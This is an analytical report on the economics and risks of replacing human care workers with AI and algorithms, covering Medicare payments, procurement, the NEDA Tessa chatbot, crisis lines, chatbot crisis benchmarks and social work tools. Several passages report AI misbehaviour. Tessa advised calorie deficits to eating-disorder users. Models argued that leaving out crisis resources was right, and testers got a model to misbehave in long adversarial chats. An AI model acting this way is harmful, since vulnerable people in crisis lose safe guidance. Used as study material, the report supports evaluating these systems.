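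Medicare's ACCESS model, a voluntary ten-year programme that began in July 2026, pays for technology-supported care of chronic conditions. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, said it introduced the model because payment "has not kept pace with technology-enabled care" (CMS, 2025). Participants receive a fixed annual amount per patient, paid monthly. For depression and anxiety, Mondaq's *CMS ACCESS Model Update* lists the amount as $180 in the initial period and $90 in the follow-on period, including the patient's 20% share. The current schedule, CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, runs to the end of 2027.

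At $25 a contact, $180 a year pays for seven conversations with a person, and $90 pays for fewer than four. Software at $1 a contact could check in every week for $52 a year. The rate allows human care, but a provider could hardly use it to fund a service built around human contact.

Under ACCESS, CMS makes full payment depend on clinical targets set relative to each patient's starting condition. Providers therefore bear more of the loss from poor results, but never more than the payment itself. If human care costs $300 a year more per patient than software, a provider would still do better financially with software, even if it missed every target and earned nothing. Symptom targets could also fail to capture a rare disaster or a patient's sense of abandonment.

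The payment formula also includes a "substitute spend adjustment", which appears to concern similar care that patients get elsewhere. If it lowers the payment when a patient also sees a therapist, participants will have a reason to discourage patients from seeing one. For patients who would otherwise have had no follow-up, ACCESS fills a gap, and the care provided at the low rate may still be useful.

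### Low bids, short budgets and other people's costs

Competitive tenders can make corner cutting worse, because the bidder who plans to spend least on staff can offer the lowest price. Hart and colleagues describe how the company ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention centre in New Jersey with a bid far below a competitor's, partly because it assumed lower wages. The contract specified the types of workers to hire, but its wording allowed guards whose previous job had been watching goods in warehouses. ESMOR also broke the contract's training requirements, and the government did little about it. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

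This is a single case, and prisons are very different from helplines, but care contracts could have the same loophole. For example, a contract for "crisis support at all hours" does not clearly require a person to provide it.

Short budget cycles also favour bidders offering cheaper, lower-quality AI. Suppose a system saves an agency $100,000 a year, but its mistakes in the first year cause $300,000 of harm in the third. A manager with an annual budget sees the saving at once and may have moved on before the harm appears. Even a careful successor would find it hard to trace the harm to the purchase.

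The cost of the harm also often falls on a different budget. In England, councils pay for social care and the National Health Service pays for hospitals. If a council saves £2,000 a year per client by replacing daily visits with automated calls, and half of those clients then have an extra hospital stay costing £5,000, the NHS pays an average of £2,500 per client. The public loses £500 per client, in addition to the harm to the clients themselves, but the council's accounts show only a saving. Costs are similarly divided in the United States, where Medicaid pays for most long nursing home stays and Medicare pays for many of the same residents' hospital care. These divided budgets create an incentive for harmful replacement, but they don't establish how often it happens.

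### How public bodies buy AI

A careful buyer could still refuse a bad system. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) examines how purchasing works through interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities, conducted between December 2023 and June 2024, and compares their accounts with the cities' handbooks and templates.

A full purchase requires a public call for proposals, scoring, and contract negotiation. The researchers conclude that cities acquire most AI without this process. Staff can buy cheap tools on a government card, accept free or donated ones, or join a contract that another government has negotiated. Existing vendors also add AI features to software that a city already uses. One procurement director said that spending thresholds exist to "triage risk", on the assumption that the most expensive projects are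 the riskiest.

The price of an AI care tool is a poor guide to how much human work it replaces. A tool that handles 9,000 contacts a year at $1 each costs $9,000, while people doing the same work at $25 a contact would cost $225,000. One city gave little oversight to purchases below a five-figure threshold, so software could take over a whole team's work there for less than the amount that triggers a review. Another city reviewed anything that involved an outside company, even donations.

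Formal purchases also required cities to sign contracts before they could try systems that vendors kept behind paywalls, and some employees regretted the terms once harms appeared. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give false information. Vendors often refused to share accuracy figures for different groups of people, and many provided no evaluation at all after deployment. Some cities tested the systems themselves, while others thought this was the vendor's job. One IT director turned down a product when its vendor called basic performance figures "proprietary". Her city had given her the authority to do this, but reviewers elsewhere could only give advice.

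The study covers city technology in general. Its sample leans towards large cities, which probably have more expertise than the average council or care charity. Three of the seven had already set up separate AI reviews, and practice may have improved since 2024.

One attempt to improve it is the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions written by the GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers on the forms from 1 to 3 using a published transparency rubric.

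Vendors were best at explaining their products' use and its limits, with 16 of the 39 forms getting full marks. But 21 forms reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Vendors who gave numbers often didn't say what data they had tested on, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and none had used a public dataset that would let a buyer compare products. One vendor, asked about performance, reported a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time needed to write reports. That describes the saving, c(e), but the buyer also needs to know b(e).

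The interviews help explain the gaps. The forms are public and searchable, so vendors treat them partly as advertising and worry about competitors and lawsuits. Some buyers also don't ask for more. One agency employee did not care how the AI worked, only "how does it solve the problem?" A vendor may disclose more in private once talks begin, and vendors and buyers both described the form as a useful start to a conversation. A buyer who relied on the form alone would usually know what a system was meant to do, but not how well it worked.

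### Auctions that restrict low bids

*Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2026) studies purchases where the buyer learns the quality only long after the deal, and where better quality costs the seller more. An ordinary auction tends to pick the worst seller, because the worst service is the cheapest to provide. Zhang shows that the best design is often an auction that accepts bids only within certain ranges. A seller who would have bid in a gap between those ranges has to move up to the next permitted price. If several sellers end up at that price and no one bids lower, a lottery picks the winner among them.

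The simplest version has a minimum price. Suppose three companies offer to handle a contact:

| Service | Seller's cost | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | $5 | $10 |
| Software with human checking | $18 | $40 |
| Staff only | $25 | $45 |

In an auction where the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, each company bids its cost. The software-only company wins, and the buyer pays the second-lowest bid, $18, for a service worth $10. With a minimum bid of $18, the two cheaper companies tie. The buyer still pays $18 but now has an even chance of getting the checked service, so the average value is $25. Instead of losing $8, the buyer gains $7 on average.

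The software-only company still wins half the time. No auction in Zhang's model could do better by favouring the more expensive sellers, because the cheap seller would also bid high if higher bids had a better chance of winning. The rule also requires the buyer to know roughly how quality rises with cost. If the cheapest system is also the best, a minimum price only wastes money, so buyers need evidence about quality before they choose the ranges.

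### Contracts against hidden downgrades

An AI vendor can also lower quality after winning the contract by quietly sending requests to a cheaper model. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) proves that a flat fee per period always makes this profitable if the buyer cannot see which model answered, because the vendor is paid the same but spends less.

Buyers can prevent vendors from using a cheaper, worse model by paying only for work that passes a quality check, but this can be expensive. Suppose a good model costs the vendor $3 per batch and passes 90% of the time, while a poor one costs $1 and passes 70% of the time. The good model costs $2 more and is 20 percentage points more likely to pass, so the buyer must pay at least $10 per passing batch ($2 divided by 0.2) to make it worthwhile for the vendor. The buyer then pays an average of $9 per batch for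 work that costs the vendor $3. The payment must be higher when the check is worse at telling good work from bad. If the poor model passed 85% of the time, the payment would have to be at least $40.

Contracts are also harder to design when the buyer can cancel at any time. A bonus for a perfect record is useless if the buyer leaves after the first failure, because the vendor never receives it. Payment per success can fail if the buyer leaves after the first success, since even a poor model will eventually succeed once. Velasevic and colleagues find a contract that works no matter when the buyer leaves. At the end, the buyer compares how likely the observed results would be from the promised model and from the cheap one. The vendor receives a fixed sum if the results are at least as likely under the promised model, and nothing otherwise.

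The contract works only if the buyer has enough bargaining power to set such terms, which a large public payer may have and a small care home does not. It also needs a quality check that measures what matters. If a helpline scores its calls by caller satisfaction, the vendor has an incentive to run a model that pleases callers, even if it fails to detect danger.

A buyer can limit the cost of better checks by using them selectively. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts under which the buyer starts with a cheap check and pays for an expensive one only when the first result makes it worthwhile. In a test on question answering with older OpenAI models, the cheap check was the length of the answer and the expensive one was a comparison by human judges. Under the best contract, the buyer sent only short answers to the judges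 and did 14% better than under the best non-adaptive contract.

The saving depends on a cheap check that provides some information about the quality of the work. In one of the paper's examples, the check provides none, so the buyer has to inspect everything. Good work is worth 2 and costs the vendor 1, but inspecting it costs another 1, which leaves the buyer with no gain. Crisis calls may be like this if checking a call properly takes as long as the call itself.

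## What happened when crisis lines automated?

In the best-known attempt to replace a helpline's staff with a chatbot, NEDA, the American eating disorders charity, planned to move its helpline users to a program called Tessa around June 1, 2023. It took Tessa offline on May 30, and the people who had used the helpline ended up with neither staff nor chatbot. AI was only one cause of the failure, along with a union dispute, legal worries and a software change by the vendor.

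### How NEDA came to close its helpline

NEDA had run the helpline for more than 20 years, by phone and online, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. Volunteers answered most calls and messages. WHYY reported 90 to 165 volunteers at any one time, with five or six paid staff and two supervisors. *National Eating Disorder Association replaces human helpline staff with an AI chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports six paid employees and roughly 200 volunteers. Many of the volunteers had recovered from eating disorders themselves. One remembered an 11-year-old girl in Greece who was terrified of telling her parents she was ill. The helpline reassured her that the illness was not her fault and suggested ways to explain it to them.

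During the pandemic the number of contacts more than doubled, and more of them came from people who were suicidal, self-harming or suffering abuse. Demand stayed high after the lockdowns ended. Staff burned out and left, and people waited up to 11 days for a reply. According to the union statement in *Chatbots Can't Care Like We Do* (Harper, 2023), the paid staff petitioned management in September 2022 for a safer and more sustainable workplace.

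Abbie Harper, one of those staff members, describes what followed in *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023). NEDA refused the staff's request to recognise their union, and they won an election on March 17, 2023. They formally notified NEDA of the certified result on March 27. Four days later, NEDA's board chair told them on a call that the helpline would close and their jobs would end in June. WHYY reports that five people lost their jobs, while Harper writes of "all four of us", possibly counting only the union's members.

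Management denied that the union had anything to do with the closure. Besides the long waits, it cited a legal reason. NEDA told volunteers in a March 31 email that federal and state rules now made it a mandated reporter, legally required to report such things as child abuse and suicide risk. It said this had changed its training and daily work and raised its insurance premiums. "We are not a crisis line", it wrote. A NEDA vice president said that the volunteers had no crisis training and that people in crisis should contact services such as 988.

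The workers called the closure retaliation and filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes. They said NEDA could have paid for adequate staffing and better training but put its money into a chatbot instead. The four-day gap makes their suspicion reasonable. NEDA's waiting times were also a real problem, and a small charity could well worry about volunteers handling suicidal children. But NEDA sent the email setting out its legal worries on the day of the dismissals, so the email is weak evidence of why management had decided on the closure.

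If the legal explanation is true, it complicates the adoption condition. Liability normally makes an institution more careful because it raises θ, the internalised share. At NEDA it would have raised w, the cost of the human service, because volunteers kept hearing things that the organisation had a duty to act on. If a law penalises an institution for mishandling what its staff hear, but not for replacing or removing those staff, the institution has a reason to do so.

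### What Tessa had been tested for

Psychologists at Washington University and elsewhere began building Tessa with NEDA's money in 2018. They wanted to reach the people with eating disorders who never get treatment, about 80% of them. Tessa was rule-based, meaning it chose from a limited set of replies that experts had written in advance. It delivered a course called Body Positive, which *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* describes as a prevention programme for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. The course had an introduction and eight conversations on topics such as media literacy, exercise and critical comments about the body. The introduction included a warning that nobody was monitoring the chat in real time.

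In a small randomised trial, college students who used Tessa had larger reductions in concern about their weight and shape than a control group, three and six months later. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*, by a different team, accepts this finding and adds that Tessa showed potential for preventing eating disorders.

The trial was decent evidence for a prevention course, but not for replacing the helpline NEDA was closing. It enrolled young women at risk of an eating disorder, while the helpline's users included children, people who were already very ill and people thinking of suicide. It also did not compare Tessa with the helpline's volunteers. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, told reporters that Tessa was not meant to offer "a listening ear, maybe like the helpline was".

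The team had also published evidence of the chatbot's dangers. Tessa asked users to set a small healthy eating goal, and when one replied "Don't eat", it congratulated the user on their hard work. Another user wrote that they felt best about their body when they were underweight and their bones showed. Tessa's stock reply to such answers praised the user for recognising a moment of confidence. The researchers fixed some of these problems, but a scripted reply is safe only if its writer has foreseen what the user will say.

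### How the deployed version differed

The company Cass ran the chatbot Tessa for the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) free of charge. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in 2022 Cass gave Tessa a "systems upgrade" with a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI. This let Tessa compose replies that no expert had written. Cass's founder said NEDA's contract covered the change. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said nobody had told the organization about it and that it would not have approved the change.

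Cass replaced a limited system with a more capable one, which made the trial results useless as a guide to the product. Fitzsimmons-Craft's team had chosen scripted replies because they thought AI was not ready for people with eating disorders. Buyers usually worry that a vendor will secretly switch to a cheaper and weaker model, which would also make trial results useless.

In October 2022, five months before it announced the closure, NEDA passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity. They showed Tessa recommending fruit over "unhealthy" snacks such as chips. Cass removed the wording, but its source was disputed. Cass's founder said it came from Tessa's script rather than from generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that the research team had written it. NEDA went ahead with the chatbot despite this warning.

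After news of the closure spread in May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant whose eating disorder began in childhood, tried Tessa. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it was soon advising her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. A doctor might give this advice to an overweight patient, but focusing on weight loss worsens an eating disorder.

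Maxwell said that NEDA officials first called the claims a lie on social media, then deleted the post after seeing the screenshots (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar answers from Tessa. NEDA took Tessa down within 24 hours of receiving Maxwell's screenshots. Maxwell and Conason were testing the chatbot, so their conversations show that it could give dangerous advice, but not how often it did or whether anyone was harmed.

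The publicity probably mattered a great deal. Maxwell tried the chatbot because she had heard it was replacing the helpline. Ostroff had complained earlier, when few people were paying attention, and that complaint led to the removal of one passage.

### What became of the helpline

NEDA did not bring the staff back. That September, it no longer offered help by phone or online chat (Meisenzahl, 2023). It still had a screening tool and a map of treatment providers, and Thompson said new programmes were in development. She also said people had confused two separate decisions, closing the helpline and promoting Tessa. That is hard to reconcile with her March 31 email, in which she told volunteers that NEDA would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology.

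Meisenzahl treats the closure as union-busting with the help of AI. NEDA's failure to reopen the helpline fits that explanation and the legal one equally well. It does not fit the idea that NEDA closed the helpline mainly because a chatbot was cheaper, since the chatbot's failure would then have been a reason to rehire. Tessa may instead have made it easier to close a service management already wanted to end, by letting NEDA present the closure as an "evolution". It is impossible to know whether NEDA would have dared to close the helpline without a chatbot to point to.

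Faith Fischetti, a volunteer, asked why NEDA could not use a chatbot to screen people at all hours and send emergencies to a crisis line, with a human helpline for everyone else. Automating first contact this way might have shortened the waits, but it would not have reduced NEDA's legal exposure.

Eating disorder chatbots have continued since Tessa. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who used a rule-based chatbot in its first six months of public service. JEM offers education and short therapeutic exercises, so it resembles what Tessa's designers intended. It is meant to reach people who would otherwise get no evidence-based support. A survey of users can show whether they liked JEM, but not how it compares with talking to a person.

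### Who answers 988

Crisis counsellors hold the conversations on the 988 Lifeline. Those at UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, take calls from the region and texts and chats from across the country, according to UPMC's *When Hope Is Hard to Come By*.

GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (August 2026) reports that people contacted the line about 7.4 million times in fiscal year 2025, 23% more than the year before.

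| | Share of contacts | Answered, by month | Average wait, by month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 68% | 89–90% | about 30 seconds |
| Texts | 17% | 95–99% | about 1 to 9 minutes |
| Chats | 15% | 77–95% | about 1 to 5 minutes |

Even with a 90% answer rate, about half a million calls a year end before a counsellor picks up. The pressure to automate will probably be strongest in text and chat, because waits and conversations are longer there and some states don't staff these services around the clock. Written conversation is also easiest for language models to handle. In some centres, counsellors already take on more than one text or chat at a time, which shortens the queue but divides their attention.

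Crisis lines use software for much of the work around the conversation. A caller chooses from a menu, and the system sends the call to a centre near the caller's approximate location. It routes texts by area code and chats by the zip code that people enter in a short survey beforehand. If nobody local answers within about two minutes for a call, or five for a text or chat, the system passes the contact to a national backup centre. The network also has a tool that forecasts demand so that centres can plan their staffing, according to GAO's July audit. Some crisis text services also use software to rank messages by risk.

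None of this replaces a counsellor's judgement in the way that Tessa was supposed to, but automation can gradually take over more of that judgement. A crisis line that uses a survey to ask for a zip code could add a question about suicidal thoughts, then use the answers to set a person's place in the queue, and eventually to decide who needs a counsellor at all. The federal office that would have to watch for this shrank from 24 people to 18 during fiscal year 2025 and lost its director.

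### The Zoroya lawsuit

Lisa Zoroya is suing the 988 Lifeline, its former administrator Vibrant Emotional Health, UPMC and Resolve Crisis Center in Pennsylvania over the suicide of her husband, Anthony. According to WPXI's *Lawsuit accuses 988 Lifeline, care providers of systemic failures* (2026), she alleges that he contacted the line on December 30, 2024 and reached an automated system rather than a trained counsellor. In answer to its prompts, he allegedly indicated that he had access to the means he intended to use. A counsellor then joined and communicated with him. He was dead by the next day, and the suit claims that nobody had arranged a wellness check or tried to follow up after he stopped responding.

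The defendants have not yet answered these allegations in court, and the automated system may not have involved AI. Its prompts could have been as simple as the survey that 988 chat users complete. The system also did not entirely replace a counsellor, since one did join. Asking people whether they have the means to kill themselves protects them only if somebody acts on the answer, so if the allegations are true, the most important questions are whether the counsellor saw his answers and what the centre's rules required once he went silent.

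### How well chatbots respond to a crisis

People in distress already turn to general-purpose chatbots, so these chatbots hold crisis conversations whether or not any helpline has arranged it. The most detailed test of how well they do comes from Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models and supplies training data for them. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. The user writes once in 299 of the conversations and almost always three times in the rest.

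For each conversation, a clinician listed between 6 and 20 criteria for a good reply and gave each a weight from 1 to 20. Three AI judges then decided by majority vote which criteria the model's last reply met. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Suppose a reply should recognise the danger (weight 15), show warmth (5), help the person stay safe tonight (10) and name a crisis line (10). A reply that does only the first two scores 20 out of 40, or 50%.

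The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. The models were much better at avoiding harmful behaviour than at taking helpful action:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model for that task |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
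| Offer usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Give safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The low figure for disclaimers means little. The AI model that drafted the criteria was instructed to cover all seven categories, so every conversation has a disclaimer criterion, whether or not it was clinically important. De-escalation matters far more, because a reply can be kind and harmless and still leave the person in as much danger as before.

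The paper's most quoted result is that models missed at least one recommended resource action in 35.3% of the conversations where they had fully recognised the crisis. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) summarises this by saying that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources", which is too strong. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these failures and found that the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. Most of the failures were incomplete or generic advice. If the sample is representative, models offered no route to a person in about 2% of the conversations where they fully recognised a crisis.

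Two per cent would still be a lot on a busy line, and a provider that chose the wrong model could do much worse. The strongest model missed a resource action in 15.9% of the crises it recognised, and the weakest in 69.6%. Llama 4 Maverick, the lowest scorer overall, met only a fifth of the criteria for noticing the crisis. Safety filters can also fail badly. One model, as its provider served it, returned no reply to 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalation, but to only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that counts only harmful replies would not count these missing replies as failures.

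Some of the shortfall may be a disagreement about what good support is. Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own replies that had missed a criterion, alongside a reply that met it, and asked which was better. The models usually preferred their own, even though they could tell which reply met the criterion once they had read it. Where the missing item was a resource, the models argued in 39.4% of their explanations that leaving it out was right. A model might, for instance, judge that another phone number would feel like a brush-off. Clinicians would have to settle whether that is ever a good reason.

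Reply length also affects the scores, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and adjusting for length moves it from first place to seventh. Someone in acute distress may not finish a reply that long on a phone. The test also covers only English and American services, and nobody knows whether a higher score leads to fewer deaths.

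Short conversations probably make the models look better than they are. In a separate exercise, testers spent about 40 exchanges trying to make a small Google model misbehave. They succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, most often because the model went along with whatever the user said. Ordinary callers are not trying to break the system, but they sometimes talk for a long time and may argue.

Newer models handle these conversations better than older ones. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. It worked with several AI companies on the test. The recent models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide, and they were much better than older ones at connecting people with human support. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared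 with 69% to 82% for older models such as GPT-4o. They still sometimes helped with requests that should have raised alarm, such as writing farewell notes to loved ones.

Mpathic, a company that tests AI for safety, found that models handled explicit suicide risk fairly well but missed subtler signs of disordered eating, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Some of its test users presented their behaviour as dieting, discipline or fitness, as many people with eating disorders do. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and newer ones have since overtaken both. A helpline like NEDA's would still need evidence that a model can recognise these subtler signs, which good results on suicide would not provide.

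### How well people respond

DistressBench does not prove that chatbots are worse than crisis counsellors, because no counsellor took the test. The clinicians' model answers scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria, and they wrote 659 of the 718 answers by revising an AI draft. Their score shows that a reply can meet the criteria, but it doesn't establish whether a tired counsellor's reply at 4 a.m. would.

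Better evidence on people comes from the Veterans Crisis Line, which the Department of Veterans Affairs runs with its own staff of about 1,150 responders. Its reviewers listen to conversations and score them on 48 standards. GAO reports that in fiscal year 2025, responders failed less than 5% of the time on all but three standards. One of the three was screening for a suicidal plan or intent, one of the most basic steps in preventing suicide, which responders failed in about 5% of reviewed conversations.

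That 5% is the failure rate on a single standard, while the 35.3% in DistressBench counts a conversation as a failure if the model missed any of several resource actions, so the two figures are not comparable. Counting any miss as a failure makes the rate much higher. A responder who failed each of the 48 standards only 3% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 48 in about 23% of conversations (0.97⁴⁸) and miss at least one in the other 77%. DistressBench similarly reports the share of conversations in which a model met every criterion. The best model managed 40.4% and the median model 2.3%, on lists averaging fewer than ten criteria. This suggests that the typical model is well below the veterans' responders, but the criteria differ too much for a firm conclusion.

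The Veterans Crisis Line is also an unusually good service. It answered 99% of calls, in an average of 8.6 seconds, and has roughly one supervisor for every nine responders. The centres behind 988 vary much more. The federal government's regular statistics on them cover the number of contacts, answer rates, waiting times and conversation length, but not whether counsellors asked about suicide. An AI system that answered every text in a second would score very well on all of these measures except perhaps conversation length.

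AI may already seem warmer than human responders. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova et al., 2025) found that raters judged AI replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders. This counts in AI's favour, because people who feel judged or brushed off may not seek help again. But the raters were onlookers reading written replies, not people in crisis, and compassion is only part of the job. In DistressBench, several models met more than 85% of the criteria for compassion but less than half of those for de-escalation.

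Tests of replies also don't measure what happens after the reply. ChatGPT recommended 988 to Sophie Rottenberg, who later died by suicide, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted the line, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). A recommendation like that would earn credit on DistressBench. A 988 counsellor can do more, such as call the emergency services. An AI system could in principle do the same, but its false alarms would then send police or ambulances to people who did not need them, and a test of replies would not measure that either.

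Deaths are the most important outcome, but differences in deaths could be too small for any of these tests to detect. PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (2026) reports nearly 4,400 fewer youth suicides than expected in the two and a half years after 988 began. The line took roughly 13 million contacts in that time. If it caused the whole drop, it prevented about one young person's death for every 3,000 contacts. An AI replacement that lost a tenth of this benefit would then cause one extra death per 30,000 contacts, or about 250 a year at the current volume. It could still score as well as the counsellors on a test of 718 conversations.

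## What has automation replaced in social work?

Social workers and caseworkers write records, assess what people need, decide who qualifies for help, and maintain a relationship with the client. The first three have been automated to different degrees. In many British councils, software drafts records for a social worker to check. In Arkansas, an algorithm replaced nurses' judgement about how much home care disabled people should get, although a person still carried out the interview. In Indiana, call centres and online forms replaced local caseworkers in deciding who received benefits. None of these systems was meant to replace the relationship with the client, but little of that relationship remained under Indiana's system.

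The Arkansas system used fixed scoring rules, and the Indiana system used web forms, scanned documents and many people on telephones. Neither was modern AI, so they can't be used to estimate how often a current language model would make mistakes. They are still useful evidence of what can happen when staff lose the power to decide a case, because they affected thousands of people and courts examined both.

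### Writing records

*Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that British social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with clients. Paperwork takes up much of the rest. AI transcription tools record meetings and produce a transcript, a summary and often draft case notes. One of the most widely used is Magic Notes, made by the company Beam. More than 100 councils and 50,000 frontline staff use it, according to an article published by the trade body techUK (2025).

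The reported time savings are large. In Kent, 29 staff tried Magic Notes and saved an average of seven hours a week each. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024) reports a 63% cut in the time social workers spent on assessments and case notes. The trial covered 184 meetings, according to Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care*. The tool also seems fairly cheap. According to CIPFA's *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council*, Solihull spent £25,000 on a 12-week pilot with 20 volunteers. If each volunteer had saved as much time as the Kent staff, the pilot would have cost about £15 per hour saved.

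Most of these figures come from the vendor or from councils that had chosen to try its product, and volunteers may be keener on a new tool than their colleagues. Time saved on writing also means little unless you subtract the time spent checking. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research body, studied 91 staff in three councils who used Magic Notes in 2024. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that staff found inaccuracies and unfounded assumptions in the summaries, which sometimes took a long time to correct.

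The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, found similar results when it interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 councils in England and Scotland, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. The social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic about AI scribes. But some spent a few minutes checking the output while others spent hours, and nobody knew how much checking was enough. They had caught errors ranging from gibberish in place of names to false reports that a client was suicidal.

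Such an error can do lasting damage, because other professionals rely on the record and it may be used as evidence in court. Parker also worries about biased summaries, which are harder to catch than plain mistakes. Summaries might consistently make women's needs sound less serious than men's without containing a false sentence. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* reports that the tool had limitations for clients who speak little or lack mental capacity. A recording of the conversation may miss much of what a social worker would notice about them.

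None of this shows that the AI's notes are worse than the ones they replace. A social worker who writes up four visits late in the evening also forgets things and mixes them up. Parker accepts that the tools, used responsibly, may do at least as well as an overstretched social worker. Councils have no detailed comparison of how accurate or biased the tools are, and many have bought them after only a limited pilot.

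### Where the saved hours go

Saving 20% of a 37-hour week frees 7.4 hours, and a social worker who spent all of that time with clients would nearly double her contact with them. Most of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace study said that, so far, they decided for themselves how to use the saved time. One team leader suggested that this could change, for instance through larger caseloads or quicker appointments.

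Kingston has already counted part of the saved time as an efficiency saving, which it says it used to improve its prevention services. In the United States, Beam's *Giving children's social care teams in Union County, New Jersey, confidence* reports that staff spent the saved time on client work and case planning. That is encouraging, but Beam sells the tool.

A council could instead use the time saved to cut posts, and whether that would hurt clients depends on how accurate the estimate is. Suppose a team of 29 people, each working 37 hours a week, loses four posts because a pilot found that Magic Notes saves seven hours per person. The team loses 148 hours a week, but the remaining 25 people save 175, so clients lose nothing. If checking the tool's output reduces the real saving to three hours each, the team saves only 75 hours and is 73 short. Taking that time from client visits, about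 three hours per person, would cut face-to-face contact by about two fifths.

Interviews at 17 councils cannot show how many councils have cut posts on these grounds or plan to. But money problems and staff shortages were among the main reasons these councils adopted the tools. Parker wants councils to set aside part of the saved time for checking before they count any of it as a saving for the service.

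### Assessing need: the Arkansas algorithm

In Arkansas, Medicaid pays for aides who help disabled people at home. Until 2016, state nurses used their own judgement to decide how many hours each person needed. They could grant up to 48 hours a week in a programme for elderly people and 56 in one for younger people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). In January 2016 the state merged the programmes into one, called ARChoices, and replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm called RUGs (Resource Utilization Groups).

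An assessor still visited and asked the questions. The software then used the diagnoses and about 60 of the answers to place the person in a group, and everyone in a group got the same allotment of hours. On some questions, a score of three instead of four could reduce a person's care by dozens of hours a month. Most people could now get fewer than 40 hours a week. The state allowed more for those who met special criteria, such as needing a machine to breathe.

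The algorithm determined only how much care each group got relative to the others, and state officials chose the number of hours. Nurses working within the same total hours might also have had to cut people's care, but a nurse with discretion could have made an exception for someone about to go without food.

About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer who fought the algorithm in court. For people with conditions such as cerebral palsy and quadriplegia, the cuts were 20–50%. Some lay in their own waste, developed bedsores because nobody turned them, or missed medical appointments. Seven people who sued the state said they had lost an average of 43% of their hours, according to the case summary in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit,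 but the Arkansas Supreme Court agreed that the seven had shown irreparable harm, which is harm that money could not put right later.

The main saving here comes from cutting care, whereas on a crisis line it comes from the counsellor's wage. One woman with cerebral palsy had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. If an hour of care costs $20, that saves almost $25,000 a year, far more than the state could save on the assessment itself. In the adoption condition, θ is negative because the institution gains money when the client loses care. Such a system can pay for itself even if it costs more to run than the nurses' judgement did.

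It is unclear whether Arkansas adopted the algorithm to cut spending. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that the federal government approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allot hours. One advantage of such a tool is that two people who give the same answers should get the same care, whichever nurse they see. State officials also said that creating ARChoices let them clear a waiting list of 554 disabled people. The programme filled a gap for those people, and some of the money saved by cutting other people's hours may have paid for their care. In September 2018 a state legislator was still asking how the algorithm had affected spending.

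The algorithm also contained mistakes that became known only because people sued. The software company had used a version that left out diabetes problems, which reduced the hours of about 19% of recipients. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours.

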